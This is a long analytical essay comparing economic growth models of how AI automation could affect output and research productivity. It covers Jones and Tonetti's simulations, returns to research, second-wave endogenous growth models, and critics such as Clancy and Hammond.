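Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer. Infinite productivity in that work adds about 19% to GDP if σ is 0.3 (the paper prints 18%) and 50% if σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output more than triples. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, even for software alone. Jones's essay also gives a figure of 19%, but for automating half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, while at 0.3 the gain would be 35%.

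These numbers are small partly because they assume that nothing else changes. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the workforce there. If they were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with σ at 0.3 and capital earning a third of income. Many would be less suited to the new work, so the gain in this case would probably fall between those two figures. New investment and new ideas would add more over time. Still, a 48% rise spread over twenty years is only 2% a year, far from explosive growth.

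### Two simulated futures

The static formula leaves out research, so Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. In their model, new ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed fraction of output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti keep the usual r of one third, so r does not explain why their forecasts are lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's. The forecasts are lower mainly because σ is low and machines take over tasks at a limited speed.

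The two versions of the simulation differ in how fast machines improve. The first, which Jones and Tonetti call a continuation of historical patterns, uses the 3.6-point lead from private business. In the second, AI is a break with the past, and every machine in the economy has the 9.5-point lead found in the computer industry.

| | Fitted to private business | Fitted to computers |
|---|---|---|
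| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |

When the model is fitted to private business, growth accelerates so slowly that people would hardly notice. The paper's introduction says growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, although its chart seems to show that rate around 2060. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The historical accounts imply that other sources of TFP were reducing growth by 0.6% a year. Some of the small acceleration comes from the simulation's assumption that this drag, which is separate from AI, fades to zero.

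In this version, growth in the distant future depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers are assumed to improve (a number chosen by introspection). If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, a modest change in the parameters decides whether growth explodes. The three paths are practically the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics in 2050 or 2080 which one the economy was on.

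When the model is fitted to the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider forty years slow for such an explosion, and they attribute the delay to "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the historical rate. If this jump in growth came ten years later, the explosion would also come roughly ten years later.

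They present the two versions as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them. Both versions rest on historical US data, but one leads to growth of 2.5% and the other to infinite income, so past automation gives only a range of possible outcomes for AI. Predicting where in that range the economy will end up still requires judging whether AI will make the rest of the economy behave more like the computer industry.

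The results have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, the machines' lead was 5 points or more, and the 1950 freeze removed essentially all TFP growth. By March, the lead was 3 points and the freeze removed 87% of TFP growth. Another version followed in May. In slides that Jones showed that month, growth in 2040 is 2.3% in the slow scenario, little changed from March, and 13% in the fast one, up from 9.6%. The slow scenario may have changed less because its feedback is too weak for small changes to matter within a few decades.

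### The next ten years, and the pace of automation

Other economists have estimated AI's effect over a single decade, without a model of the long run. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, TFP would be less than 1% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher on theirs, both far short of explosive growth.

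More recent forecasts from this side of the debate are still modest, but they allow for far more capable AI. In his May 2026 talk, Jones noted that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every human result on the company's two-hour coding exam, and he said AI agents might automate most coding within a decade. Yet in his slow scenario, income in 2040 is only 4% above trend. That is about 0.2 points a year, which falls between the two estimates from 2024. The comparison is rough because AI could contribute 0.7 points a year without raising growth at all if older technologies contributed less than before. Conversable Economist also expects modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

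Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He grants that there is a case for "this time is different", because automating intelligence may have broader effects than earlier inventions. But he argues that such changes take time. Self-driving cars succeeded in a desert race in 2005 and were still spreading slowly twenty years later. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, though, and there are now more radiologists, with higher pay.

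Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long people will remain the weak link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to this issue. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks Jones's own model would produce it if automation were faster. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. After that, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and automated tasks would no longer matter, and growth would be limited by things like energy.

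That forecast depends on robots that can do general physical work around the end of this decade. Much of the evidence for it concerns cognitive work, including measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, and the blogger simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical tasks. The objection to the data is stronger, because the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023 and so contain almost nothing about recent AI. The rate of automation in private business had slowed slightly since 2000, but in software, one of the first industries affected by AI, it had risen substantially before the series ended in 2017.

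## The view that AI changes the parameters themselves

The usual estimate of r, about one third, comes from decades in which people did the research. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to AI assumes that λ and β describe the discovery of knowledge, whoever or whatever does it. Economists who doubt this think the estimates partly measure human traits, such as how slowly people communicate and how long they take to learn. If so, r could rise or fall when AI takes over the research. Trammell and Korinek argue that both λ and β may differ for AI. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the modellers themselves recognise this weakness.

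### More researchers or larger ones

AI could lower λ by increasing duplicated work. Copies of one model learned from the same material, so they are likely to try the same things. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, warn that AI may increase duplication. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite evidence that scientists who use AI publish more papers while the range of topics shrinks. But they also cite a case in which an AI tool drew biologists towards neglected proteins.

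AI could also raise λ. Trammell and Korinek point out that human research can expand only by adding separate brains, which exchange information slowly. With AI, a laboratory could build one larger system whose parts share information almost at once. They suggest that ignoring this possibility would be like estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm rather than gather in cities or laboratories.

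The value of λ matters more as research effort grows. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and another ten years at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000. If research input rose by as much, progress would be 4,000 times as fast with λ at 1 but only 64 times as fast with λ at 0.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Research on chips grew 18-fold in fifty years, so even that record is weak evidence about λ at such a scale. The essay from Epoch AI calls this extrapolation implausible.

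In an extreme case, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Automating research would then only bring growth closer to the maximum. Better technology might raise the maximum, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how quickly.

Almeida and colleagues make λ proportional to the logarithm of AI's output, assuming that AI lets researchers simulate many ideas in parallel and abandon dead ends sooner. The growth rate of technology then rises without limit if the number of researchers grows, but settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast AI improves if the number is constant. They don't estimate the relation between λ and AI's output from data, and in their model people still do the research, with AI as their tool.

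The effect of a change in λ also depends on λ's starting value, which we cannot infer from past growth. If AI raised λ by 0.2, r would rise from 0.32 to 0.39 if λ started at 1 and β was 3.1, but from 0.32 to 0.97 if λ started at 0.1 and β was 0.31.

### Why ideas get harder to find

The best-known explanation for a high β based on human limits is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones described in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, researchers must learn more before they can add to it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises his evidence: training takes longer, researchers reach their most productive years later, and teams do work that individuals used to do.

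AI may avoid much of this burden. Training a model is expensive, but every copy then starts with everything the model has learned, and a single system can cover fields that would otherwise need a team. But AI cannot avoid the part of β that comes from the ideas themselves. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI also has to look for the hard ones.

Nobody knows how β divides between the two parts, but the division affects how much AI could raise r. With λ at 1 and β at 3, r is one third. If the burden of knowledge accounts for a third of β, an AI system free of that burden would face a β of 2, and r would rise to one half. For r to exceed 1, the level at which AI research could accelerate growth without any automation of production, the burden would have to account for more than two thirds of β. Avoiding the burden that has built up so far would also give AI an immediate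 gain, but it would raise research productivity only once, whereas a lower β would slow every later decline.

Trammell and Korinek give another reason why β might fall, which they take from a 2019 paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. Many discoveries combine existing ideas, and a person can consider only a few ideas at once. As the stock of ideas grows, people miss more of the useful combinations. A large AI model could consider more ideas at once, so β would be lower for research by models that kept growing.

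Almeida and colleagues model a similar effect. In their equation, β falls as the stock of AI technology grows relative to all other technology, reaching zero when the AI stock is about 2.7 times as large. They find that the ratio of the two stocks eventually stops changing, so β stops falling and AI does not cause an explosion. In this model too, people still do all the research.

In another of their models, AI technology speeds up research on general technology and vice versa, while the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8 in both fields, β at 3.1 for general technology and β at 0.4 for AI, a figure taken from the semiconductor industry. General technology then grows by 1.6% a year in the long run and AI technology by 5.2%. Growth explodes in this model if the product of the two λs (0.64) exceeds the product of the two βs (1.24). If AI halved the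 β of general technology to 1.55, the product of the βs would fall to 0.62 and growth would explode, even with people doing all the research. Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion needs unlikely parameter values. But their main values for β come from research by people, so the conclusion assumes that AI would not change β.

### Experiments, data and computing power

Estimates of r also depend on what researchers had to work with. A chemist needs instruments, materials and time for reactions to finish, and laboratories have usually added equipment as they added chemists. An estimate based only on the number of chemists therefore includes the effect of the added equipment. AI could multiply the amount of thinking done while equipment grows at its old pace.

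Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, with σ equal to 1 between them. If both grew by 40% a year, TFP growth would approach 13%, as in the earlier example. If thinking grew by 40% but experiments by only 4%, research input would grow by about 21%, and TFP growth would approach 7%. Someone who counted only researchers, human and artificial, would conclude that r had fallen to about 0.17, although ideas had become no harder to find. With σ below 1, the shortage of experiments would hold research back even more.

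Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this for individual research fields. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. AI can therefore shift the returns to research spending by different amounts in software design and in cancer treatment. Returns may rise where computer simulations can replace experiments, because computing power is the input that has grown fastest.

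Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that the scarce input to research is information from the real economy. People learn by making and using things, and without that information even a large number of AIs as capable as Einstein might run out of useful work. AI models have improved quickly partly because the internet held so much recorded knowledge, and further progress may require recording much of what people learn at work. Research input would then grow roughly as fast as world output, around 3% a year, rather than as fast as computing capacity, which has recently grown by about 130% a year.

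AI can also create work for the people who use it. Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which bioscientists spent more time checking data and supervising laboratory robots after automation was introduced.

### Parameters that change only because f does

Some of the numbers in growth models change with automation even if λ and β stay fixed. The usual equation for production is

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

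where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. If machines take over a share f of labour's tasks and σ is 1, the same share of labour's exponent passes to capital:

new exponent on capital = α + f(1−α)

If α is 0.4 and f is 0.2, the exponent rises to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Reinvestment then multiplies TFP growth by 1/(1−0.52), or 2.1, up from 1.7. TFP growth of 1.3% a year would support output growth of 2.7% instead of 2.2%.

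Automating research has a similar effect on β. Suppose that machines perform a share f of research tasks and that their number rises in proportion to output, which itself rises in proportion to A × L. Better technology then supplies more machine researchers, so research input contains a factor of A^f, and the growth equation becomes

growth of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−(β−λf))

The effective β is β − λf. For λ = 1, β = 3 and α = 0.4, the results are as follows.

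| Automated share f | Capital's exponent, if f is in production | Effective β, if f is in research | Long-run return to human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The last row matches a result that Trammell and Korinek derive: if AI automates all research but no production, steady growth rises from a third to a half of population growth. Almeida and colleagues note that if β were 0.66, automating 66% of research tasks would be enough for an explosion. If β is 3, even full automation of research leaves the effective β well above zero.

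Ideas are as hard to find at the bottom of the table as at the top, and only the number of machines searching for them changes. An economist who estimated β at one level of automation and used it at another would make the mistake Lucas described, but including f in the model avoids it. Davidson and colleagues include f, so lowering their β to allow for automated research would count the same effect twice. Past estimates of β may already contain some of the effect, because machines did part of the research in the years they cover. If those estimates were based only on the number of people doing research, the true β may be somewhat higher than the estimate.

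### Models in which AI makes research less productive or less adventurous

Mi and colleagues divide research into two steps. AI first sorts the existing stock of knowledge and passes on a refined part of it, and people then combine what they receive into new ideas. If x is the amount of refined knowledge, measured relative to a fixed reference level, then

productivity of a researcher = constant × exp(a ln x − b (ln x)²)

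The first term in the exponent represents the benefit of more ideas to build on, and the second represents the burden of having too many. Productivity rises with x until ln x reaches a/(2b), then falls.

A better AI filters knowledge more strictly, which helps people who have too much to read but may also discard something useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of groove patterns that were designed for space shuttle runways and later made highways safer. An AI tool built for road engineers might have filtered out runway research as irrelevant. When x is a little below its best level, faster AI progress removes knowledge that people could still have used, and research productivity falls. Mi and colleagues call this range the "AI trap".

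In the long run, technology grows at a rate proportional to the rate at which AI improves, both inside and outside the trap, so growth can rise even as researchers become less productive. If AI progress became 50% faster and each researcher became 10% less productive, long-run growth would still rise by 50%, but the share of people working in research would have to rise by two thirds. The trap depends on the assumption that AI can only refine knowledge and people must do all the creating, so the model doesn't describe research in which AI also has the ideas. Mi and colleagues don't fit the model to data, so it doesn't show whether any economy is near the trap.

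Bazzichi and colleagues reach a pessimistic result by modelling competition between firms. In their model, a firm makes a discovery by combining two existing ideas, and chooses how closely related those ideas are. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances. AI helps with every combination, but most with distant ones, which gives firms more reason to try them. But the inventor earns monopoly profits only until the next invention replaces the product. AI also helps rivals, and a distant combination opens up new opportunities for them, so firms may prefer a smaller advance that is less likely to attract successors.

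In the main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, and closer ones after that. Growth keeps rising because discoveries become more frequent. In another simulation, distant combinations bring larger advances and open up more opportunities for rivals, and congestion among researchers is weaker. Distance then peaks when AI does about 25% of tasks, and growth peaks when it does about 70%. The shift back to closer ideas requires that distant discoveries create more opportunities for later researchers than close ones do. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to combine more distant ideas.

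Trammell and Korinek describe a related result by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that rewards investment in the other stage, so growth falls. Effects like these come from how firms earn money from discoveries, so a change in patent law could alter them without any change in AI. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection may encourage more radical research.

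Whether AI first encourages or discourages exploratory research depends on the model. Bazzichi and colleagues find that a little automation encourages exploration and a lot discourages it. They report that two 2025 papers by Joshua Gans find the reverse, with modest AI favouring incremental work and only very capable AI favouring novel research.

### Keeping the historical value as a best guess

Someone who accepts all these mechanisms could still use the historical estimates. If AI might raise or lower r and nobody can say which, there is no reason to replace one third with another number.

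This reply is stronger for r as a whole than for its parts. The arguments from the burden of knowledge and the limits of the brain both imply a lower β for AI. There are plausible arguments for both a higher and a lower λ. A shortage of experiments or data, for example, would reduce what additional AI researchers achieve. These effects might roughly cancel in r, but there is no particular reason why they should, and none of the papers measures their sizes.

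Even if λ and β both fell and the long-run r stayed close to its historical value, the effects would not cancel at every date. A lower λ, or a shortage of experiments, slows progress as soon as research input expands. A lower β helps only as technology advances. Once A has doubled, research is twice as productive with a β of 2 as with a β of 3. Growth could therefore fall short of the forecast for years and then exceed it.

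How much this matters depends on the forecast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, full automation makes any positive r sufficient for explosive growth, so one third is a good enough guess. But the return that Davidson and colleagues use for software research is almost exactly at the threshold for an explosion from software alone. Even if it remains the best guess, a small shift in either direction determines whether the explosion happens.

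## The view that no calibrated model can be trusted this far from its data

People who argue over the values of λ and β take the growth equation for granted, but some economists doubt the equation too. Economists built growth models to explain economies that grow by 2 or 3% a year, and nobody has been able to check one against a world economy growing by 30%.

### When a simplification stops being harmless

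In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen to growth if AI could do most or all of the work that people do now. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, took the sceptical side. He thought such AI would very likely raise growth, but gave only a 10 to 20% chance that growth would reach ten times its past rate for a decade or more. For output per person, that means about 20% a year, which would produce roughly as much growth in ten years as the past rate does in 90.

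Economists have to leave almost everything out of a model, so they try to leave out things that make little difference to the answer. Clancy worries that what makes little difference at 2% growth may matter a lot at 20%. The idea production function, for example, has no term for the time it takes for crops to ripen, diseases to progress in a clinical trial or planners to approve a building. These delays have always existed, and growth was steady despite them. If everything else sped up tenfold, any of them might determine the outcome, and a good fit to past data can't show which of them would.

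Clancy would therefore trust the models on the direction of AI's effect but not on its size. He also speculates that if careful reasoning reveals little about an economy unlike any we have observed, then AI, which supplies more reasoning, may change the world less than optimists expect. This doesn't quite follow, because researchers also learn by running experiments, and AI could do the same.

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes Clancy and goes further. He argues that the models fail under explosive growth because incomes become infinite, and that such growth would require firms and consumers to adapt at once. But the impossibility of infinite incomes doesn't rule out growth of 30%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's result held with investment delays of a few years.

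Erdil and Besiroglu share Clancy's worry about extrapolating models "beyond the regime in which they have been observed to work", and give it as a reason not to be highly confident in explosive growth. But they also consider a probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks. Clancy's estimate is 20% or lower, so the same doubt about the models has led to quite different forecasts.

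### Knife edges and curve fitting

Samuel Hammond makes a more technical objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the simplest model where machines do all the work, growth is steady only if b, the exponent on capital, is exactly 1. If b is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, growth keeps accelerating without limit. Hammond regards the explosive forecasts as a trivial consequence of this requirement, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

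Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + b > 1, is less delicate. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates for any b above 0.68. Hammond replies that r would drift towards zero unless there were a major technological breakthrough. If he is right, the condition is a knife edge again, because b must exceed 0.9 when r is 0.1 and must exceed 1 when r reaches zero. He supports his claim with an analogy rather than an estimate, saying that Qatar has access to so many migrant workers that one more adds very little. But Qatar is an example of adding labour and little else, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that investors would add factories along with the AI workers.

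The knife edge also matters less over decades than over the very long run. If technology stood still, b were 0.9, and capital, including AI workers, grew by 40% a year at first, capital growth would take about 25 years to slow to 20%. By then there would be 1,000 times as much capital. With b at 0.5, growth would slow to 20% within five years. A forecast of this century therefore depends much more on whether b is nearer 0.9 or 0.5 than on whether it is exactly 1.

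Hammond's stronger argument is that calibration is often little more than curve fitting. He cites the economist David Deming on a long dispute about why some countries are richer than others. Depending on what economists assume about the production function, differences in skills and schooling explain anywhere between 0 and 100% of the gap. Economists have plenty of data on this question, but the answer depends on an assumption that nobody can verify.

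Hammond's own forecast has the same weakness, because it also extrapolates a curve fitted to a period when no technology could do most human work. He relies on work by Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. On this view, the US series has only one break in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Hammond expects AI to increase the yearly amount, which would speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only temporarily.

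His last objection is that increasing returns in one firm don't guarantee increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria that spends its profits on better ways of making pizza may expand faster and faster until its customers get tired of pizza and want hamburgers. Those improvements don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. A family of growth models is based on this observation.

### Three explanations of the same steady growth

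Any growth model has to explain why the number of researchers rose so much in the past century while growth did not. In the first endogenous growth models, which Paul Romer and others published around 1990, β is zero, so ideas do not get harder to find:

growth of A = constant × R^λ

These models are fully endogenous, meaning that research incentives determine growth even in the long run. In them, if research input grows by 4% a year and λ is 1, the growth rate doubles about every 18 years. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that nothing like this had happened. His semi-endogenous model fixed the problem by making β positive.

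Other economists kept β at zero for each product and let the number of products, M, grow with the population. Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the literature review, calls these "second-wave" models. A simple version is

growth of A = constant × (R/M)^λ

output per person = constant × M^v × A

where A is now the efficiency with which firms make a typical product and v measures how much people gain from variety. When the population doubles, there are twice as many researchers but also twice as many products for them to improve. Each product gets the same attention as before, so A keeps growing at the same rate. Inventors keep adding products because each of them needs a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of inventing, and a new product provides one.

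The table compares the three families, assuming λ is 1. The last column is for the case where AI multiplies research input by ten once, with no further feedback.

| Model | Why growth stayed near 2% | Long-run growth per person with a constant population | Effect of ten times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully endogenous | No explanation | Continues | Technology grows ten times as fast, permanently |
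| Semi-endogenous | Ideas got harder to find | Zero | Technology grows ten times as fast at first, then slows to its old rate |
| Second-wave | New products absorbed the extra researchers | Continues | More variety and unchanged growth if new products absorb the research; ten times the growth if they do not |

Some models predict an even smaller effect. In an interview on Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell described models in which growth is limited because innovators need a temporary monopoly to earn back their costs, and innovations that come too quickly don't leave enough time for that. For simplicity, these models usually treat research as spending on equipment. Read literally, they imply that automating research would change nothing, since machines already do all of it. Trammell thinks that reading is too extreme and that Jones's model is closer to the truth. Still, models that agree about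 the past century predict effects of automating research that range from none to a singularity.

Data on past growth have not settled which family of models is right. Several statistical tests published between 2006 and 2011 favoured second-wave models, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite tests from 2017 and 2022 that favour semi-endogenous models. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* why the dispute has lasted since the 1990s. A research subsidy might raise growth permanently, or it might raise growth for decades and then leave output on a higher path with the old growth rate. Economists would need a very long data series to tell which had happened.

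Evidence on individual products looked more promising. Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that it takes ever more researchers to keep improving the same product at a constant rate, which contradicts the assumption that β is zero for each product. Aghion and colleagues responded with a model in which products run out of room for improvement and new ones replace them. Film cameras, for example, improved until there was little left to improve, and then digital cameras gave researchers new things to improve. In this model, research gets harder on every product, but the economy still grows steadily.

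Aghion and colleagues calibrated the model to data on US businesses. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, long-run growth per person would fall from 2% to 1.78% in their model, but to zero in a semi-endogenous model. Much of this difference comes from the assumption that a new product's starting quality is proportional to the average quality of existing products. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed quality instead, their model would become semi-endogenous.

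### What second-wave models imply about automation

Trammell worried that people who forecast AI's effects had relied too much on semi-endogenous models, partly by accident, because Jones, the models' main proponent, is also interested in AI. His examples include his own review with Korinek, Davidson's 2021 report and GATE. If he is right, the agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share an equation. This worry led him to work out what automation would do if the second-wave account were correct, and he described the results in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of a 2025 paper.

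Trammell started from an observation in Davidson's report about a model that Pietro Peretto published in 2018. For most parameter values, growth in Peretto's model would accelerate towards infinity if the range of products stopped expanding and total research stayed constant. Trammell found that in almost every second-wave model, including Peretto's for any parameter values, quickly shrinking the range of products would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time.

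As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the population is constant, A grows by 2% a year, λ is 1 and v is 0.5.

- Society stops making half of its products and moves their researchers to the other half. The loss of variety cuts output by 29%.
- Each remaining product now has twice as many researchers, so A grows by 4% a year. After about 17 years, output is back to where it would have been without the cut.
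- Society halves the range again. A then grows by 8% a year and makes up the loss in about nine years. The next halving takes about four years to pay off, and the one after that about two.
- The waiting times add up to about 35 years, by which point output is infinite. Deeper and faster cuts would get there sooner.

Nobody can keep halving the number of products forever or retrain camera engineers as chemists overnight. But even a limited version of the policy should still bring enormous gains in these models, and any country, large firm or charitable foundation could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be worth as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. It concludes that the spread of research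 over more products is not the main reason growth failed to accelerate.

Peretto's model shows how hard it is to repair this kind of theory. Most second-wave models have their own knife-edge condition, that β must be exactly zero for each product. Trammell thinks Peretto's model avoids this condition but makes the problem with variety worse.

Trammell found that only the first second-wave model, published by Alwyn Young in 1998, escapes the problem. Young assumed that adding researchers to a product runs into severe diminishing returns. Progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand researchers to a million would speed progress up by only about a third. Dropping products would then achieve little. Aghion and colleagues also capped how fast a product can improve, after Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem to them. The 2026 working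 paper calls severe diminishing returns empirically questionable and argues that assuming them nearly assumes the answer, since extra researchers could then hardly speed up growth in any case.

A supporter of second-wave models therefore has two options, which lead to very different forecasts. The first is to accept that a product can improve only so fast, however many researchers work on it. Trammell finds this plausible, because no team, human or artificial, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If AI then automated everything, robots would build more robots and get steadily better at it. If the number of robots grew by 10% a year at first and their efficiency improved by 2% a year, their growth rate would double every 35 years and reach 30% after about 55. Growth would rise without limit, but output would not become infinite in finite time.

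The second option is to accept that the economy has been very inefficient all along. On this view, inventors kept working on slightly different products to get their own patents when they could have improved a few products very quickly. AI researchers that coordinated better could then cause extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of a few generations ago and could not build anything. Trammell considers this option much less likely.

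Trammell's analysis partly supports the objection, because two models that fit the same past can differ by decades in their forecasts, or on whether a singularity is possible at all. It also limits the objection, because economists can reject a model for what it implies about cases outside the data. His best guess is still that rising difficulty explains most of the long fall in progress per researcher. He doesn't dismiss the alternative, since many growth theorists believe it, but he suspects that theorists write more about second-wave models partly because those models are harder to get right.

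### A forecast of 2% is also an extrapolation

In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu responds to the charge of curve fitting by arguing that the semi-endogenous model explains both why growth accelerated when higher output fed more people and why it was steady after higher output no longer led to population growth. Fitting both periods is some evidence that the model describes a structural relation, one that holds when conditions change.

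The same equation may fit both the distant past and the last century, but apparently only with different parameters. On the podcast, Trammell noted that Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the distant past implies that ideas were barely getting harder to find (a β near zero), while data for the last century imply a β of about 3. He doubts that the two are comparable. For most of history, growth meant more people, while modern growth has mainly meant new and better goods. If so, A does not measure the same thing in both periods, and the model's success across them is less impressive than it looks.

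The measure of output could change again. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster while real GDP growth hardly changed. On the podcast he gave the example of an economy whose only good is horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles measured consumption, so enough horses would make it arbitrarily large. Yet no number of horses would make people as well off as a middle-class American today. A forecast of 30% growth could therefore be right about technology and wrong about GDP, or the reverse.

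Even so, 2% isn't a safe default. In the semi-endogenous model, growth slows as population growth slows, so anyone who expects 2% until 2100 without help from AI is relying on a different model, perhaps one like that of Aghion and colleagues. Clancy doesn't predict an unchanged 2% either, and he also argues from a model, in which machines gradually take over research tasks while the remaining tasks get harder, and the two effects cancel out. Writing down such a model at least shows which assumption produces the result. In Clancy's example, steady growth depends on machines taking over about 1% of tasks a year, which other economists can dispute or try to measure.

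Leaving a bottleneck out of a model can also make its forecast too low. If slow communication between researchers has held research back, as Trammell suggests, AI could remove a limit that the model never included.

Anyone who distrusts the models still has to estimate the chance of explosive growth without them. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30% chance that growth models still work at such speeds, and that explosive growth is 90% likely if they do. If she gives it a 10% chance should the models fail, her overall probability is 34%. If she gives it 40%, the total is 55%. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree largely about how likely explosive growth is if the models fail. Clancy points to electricity and computers, which left growth at 2%, while Besiroglu points to the farming and industrial revolutions, after which growth was many times faster. Besiroglu ended the debate by suggesting a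 range of 25 to 75%.

Some forecasts depend on the models much more than others. Dates depend on them most, because they vary with λ, the starting speed of each feedback loop and the form of the equation. Thresholds for partial automation are also sensitive to the choice of equations. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 17% for software and hardware research comes from semi-endogenous equations. If there is a limit on how fast any technology can improve, research on software and hardware alone cannot produce a singularity at any value of r. The claim about full automation depends much less on the models. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, and are cheap enough, output can grow about as fast as the machines multiply. This is true in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation without technological progress and in second-wave models with a limit on improvement. The claim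 could still fail if land, energy or some other input ran short, but it does not depend on economists having chosen the right idea production function.

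## Whether returns to research belong to ideas or to human researchers

Forecasts of anything short of full automation depend on r. The usual value for the whole economy, about one third, agrees with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), an influential study that measured how much research it took to keep various technologies improving. Whether that value also applies to AI depends on how much the study's results reflect the ideas themselves and how much they reflect the people who looked for them.

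### How Bloom and colleagues measured research

They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers behind it. For the US economy, they calculate the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes research and software, by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If spending is $10 billion and the wage is $100,000, they count 100,000 "effective" researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, cite a 23-fold rise in the number of effective researchers since the 1930s, while TFP growth was flat or falling.

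Output is measured by TFP for the whole economy, transistor density for chips, yields for crops and years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. For the US economy, it halved about every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. Research effort therefore has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) put it.

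Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by about 5.3% a year. If λ is 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows, so the study's β of 3.1 for the whole economy implies that technology grew by about 1.7% a year. In chips, research productivity fell faster, by about 7% a year, but chip density grew by about 35% a year, so β is only about 0.2.

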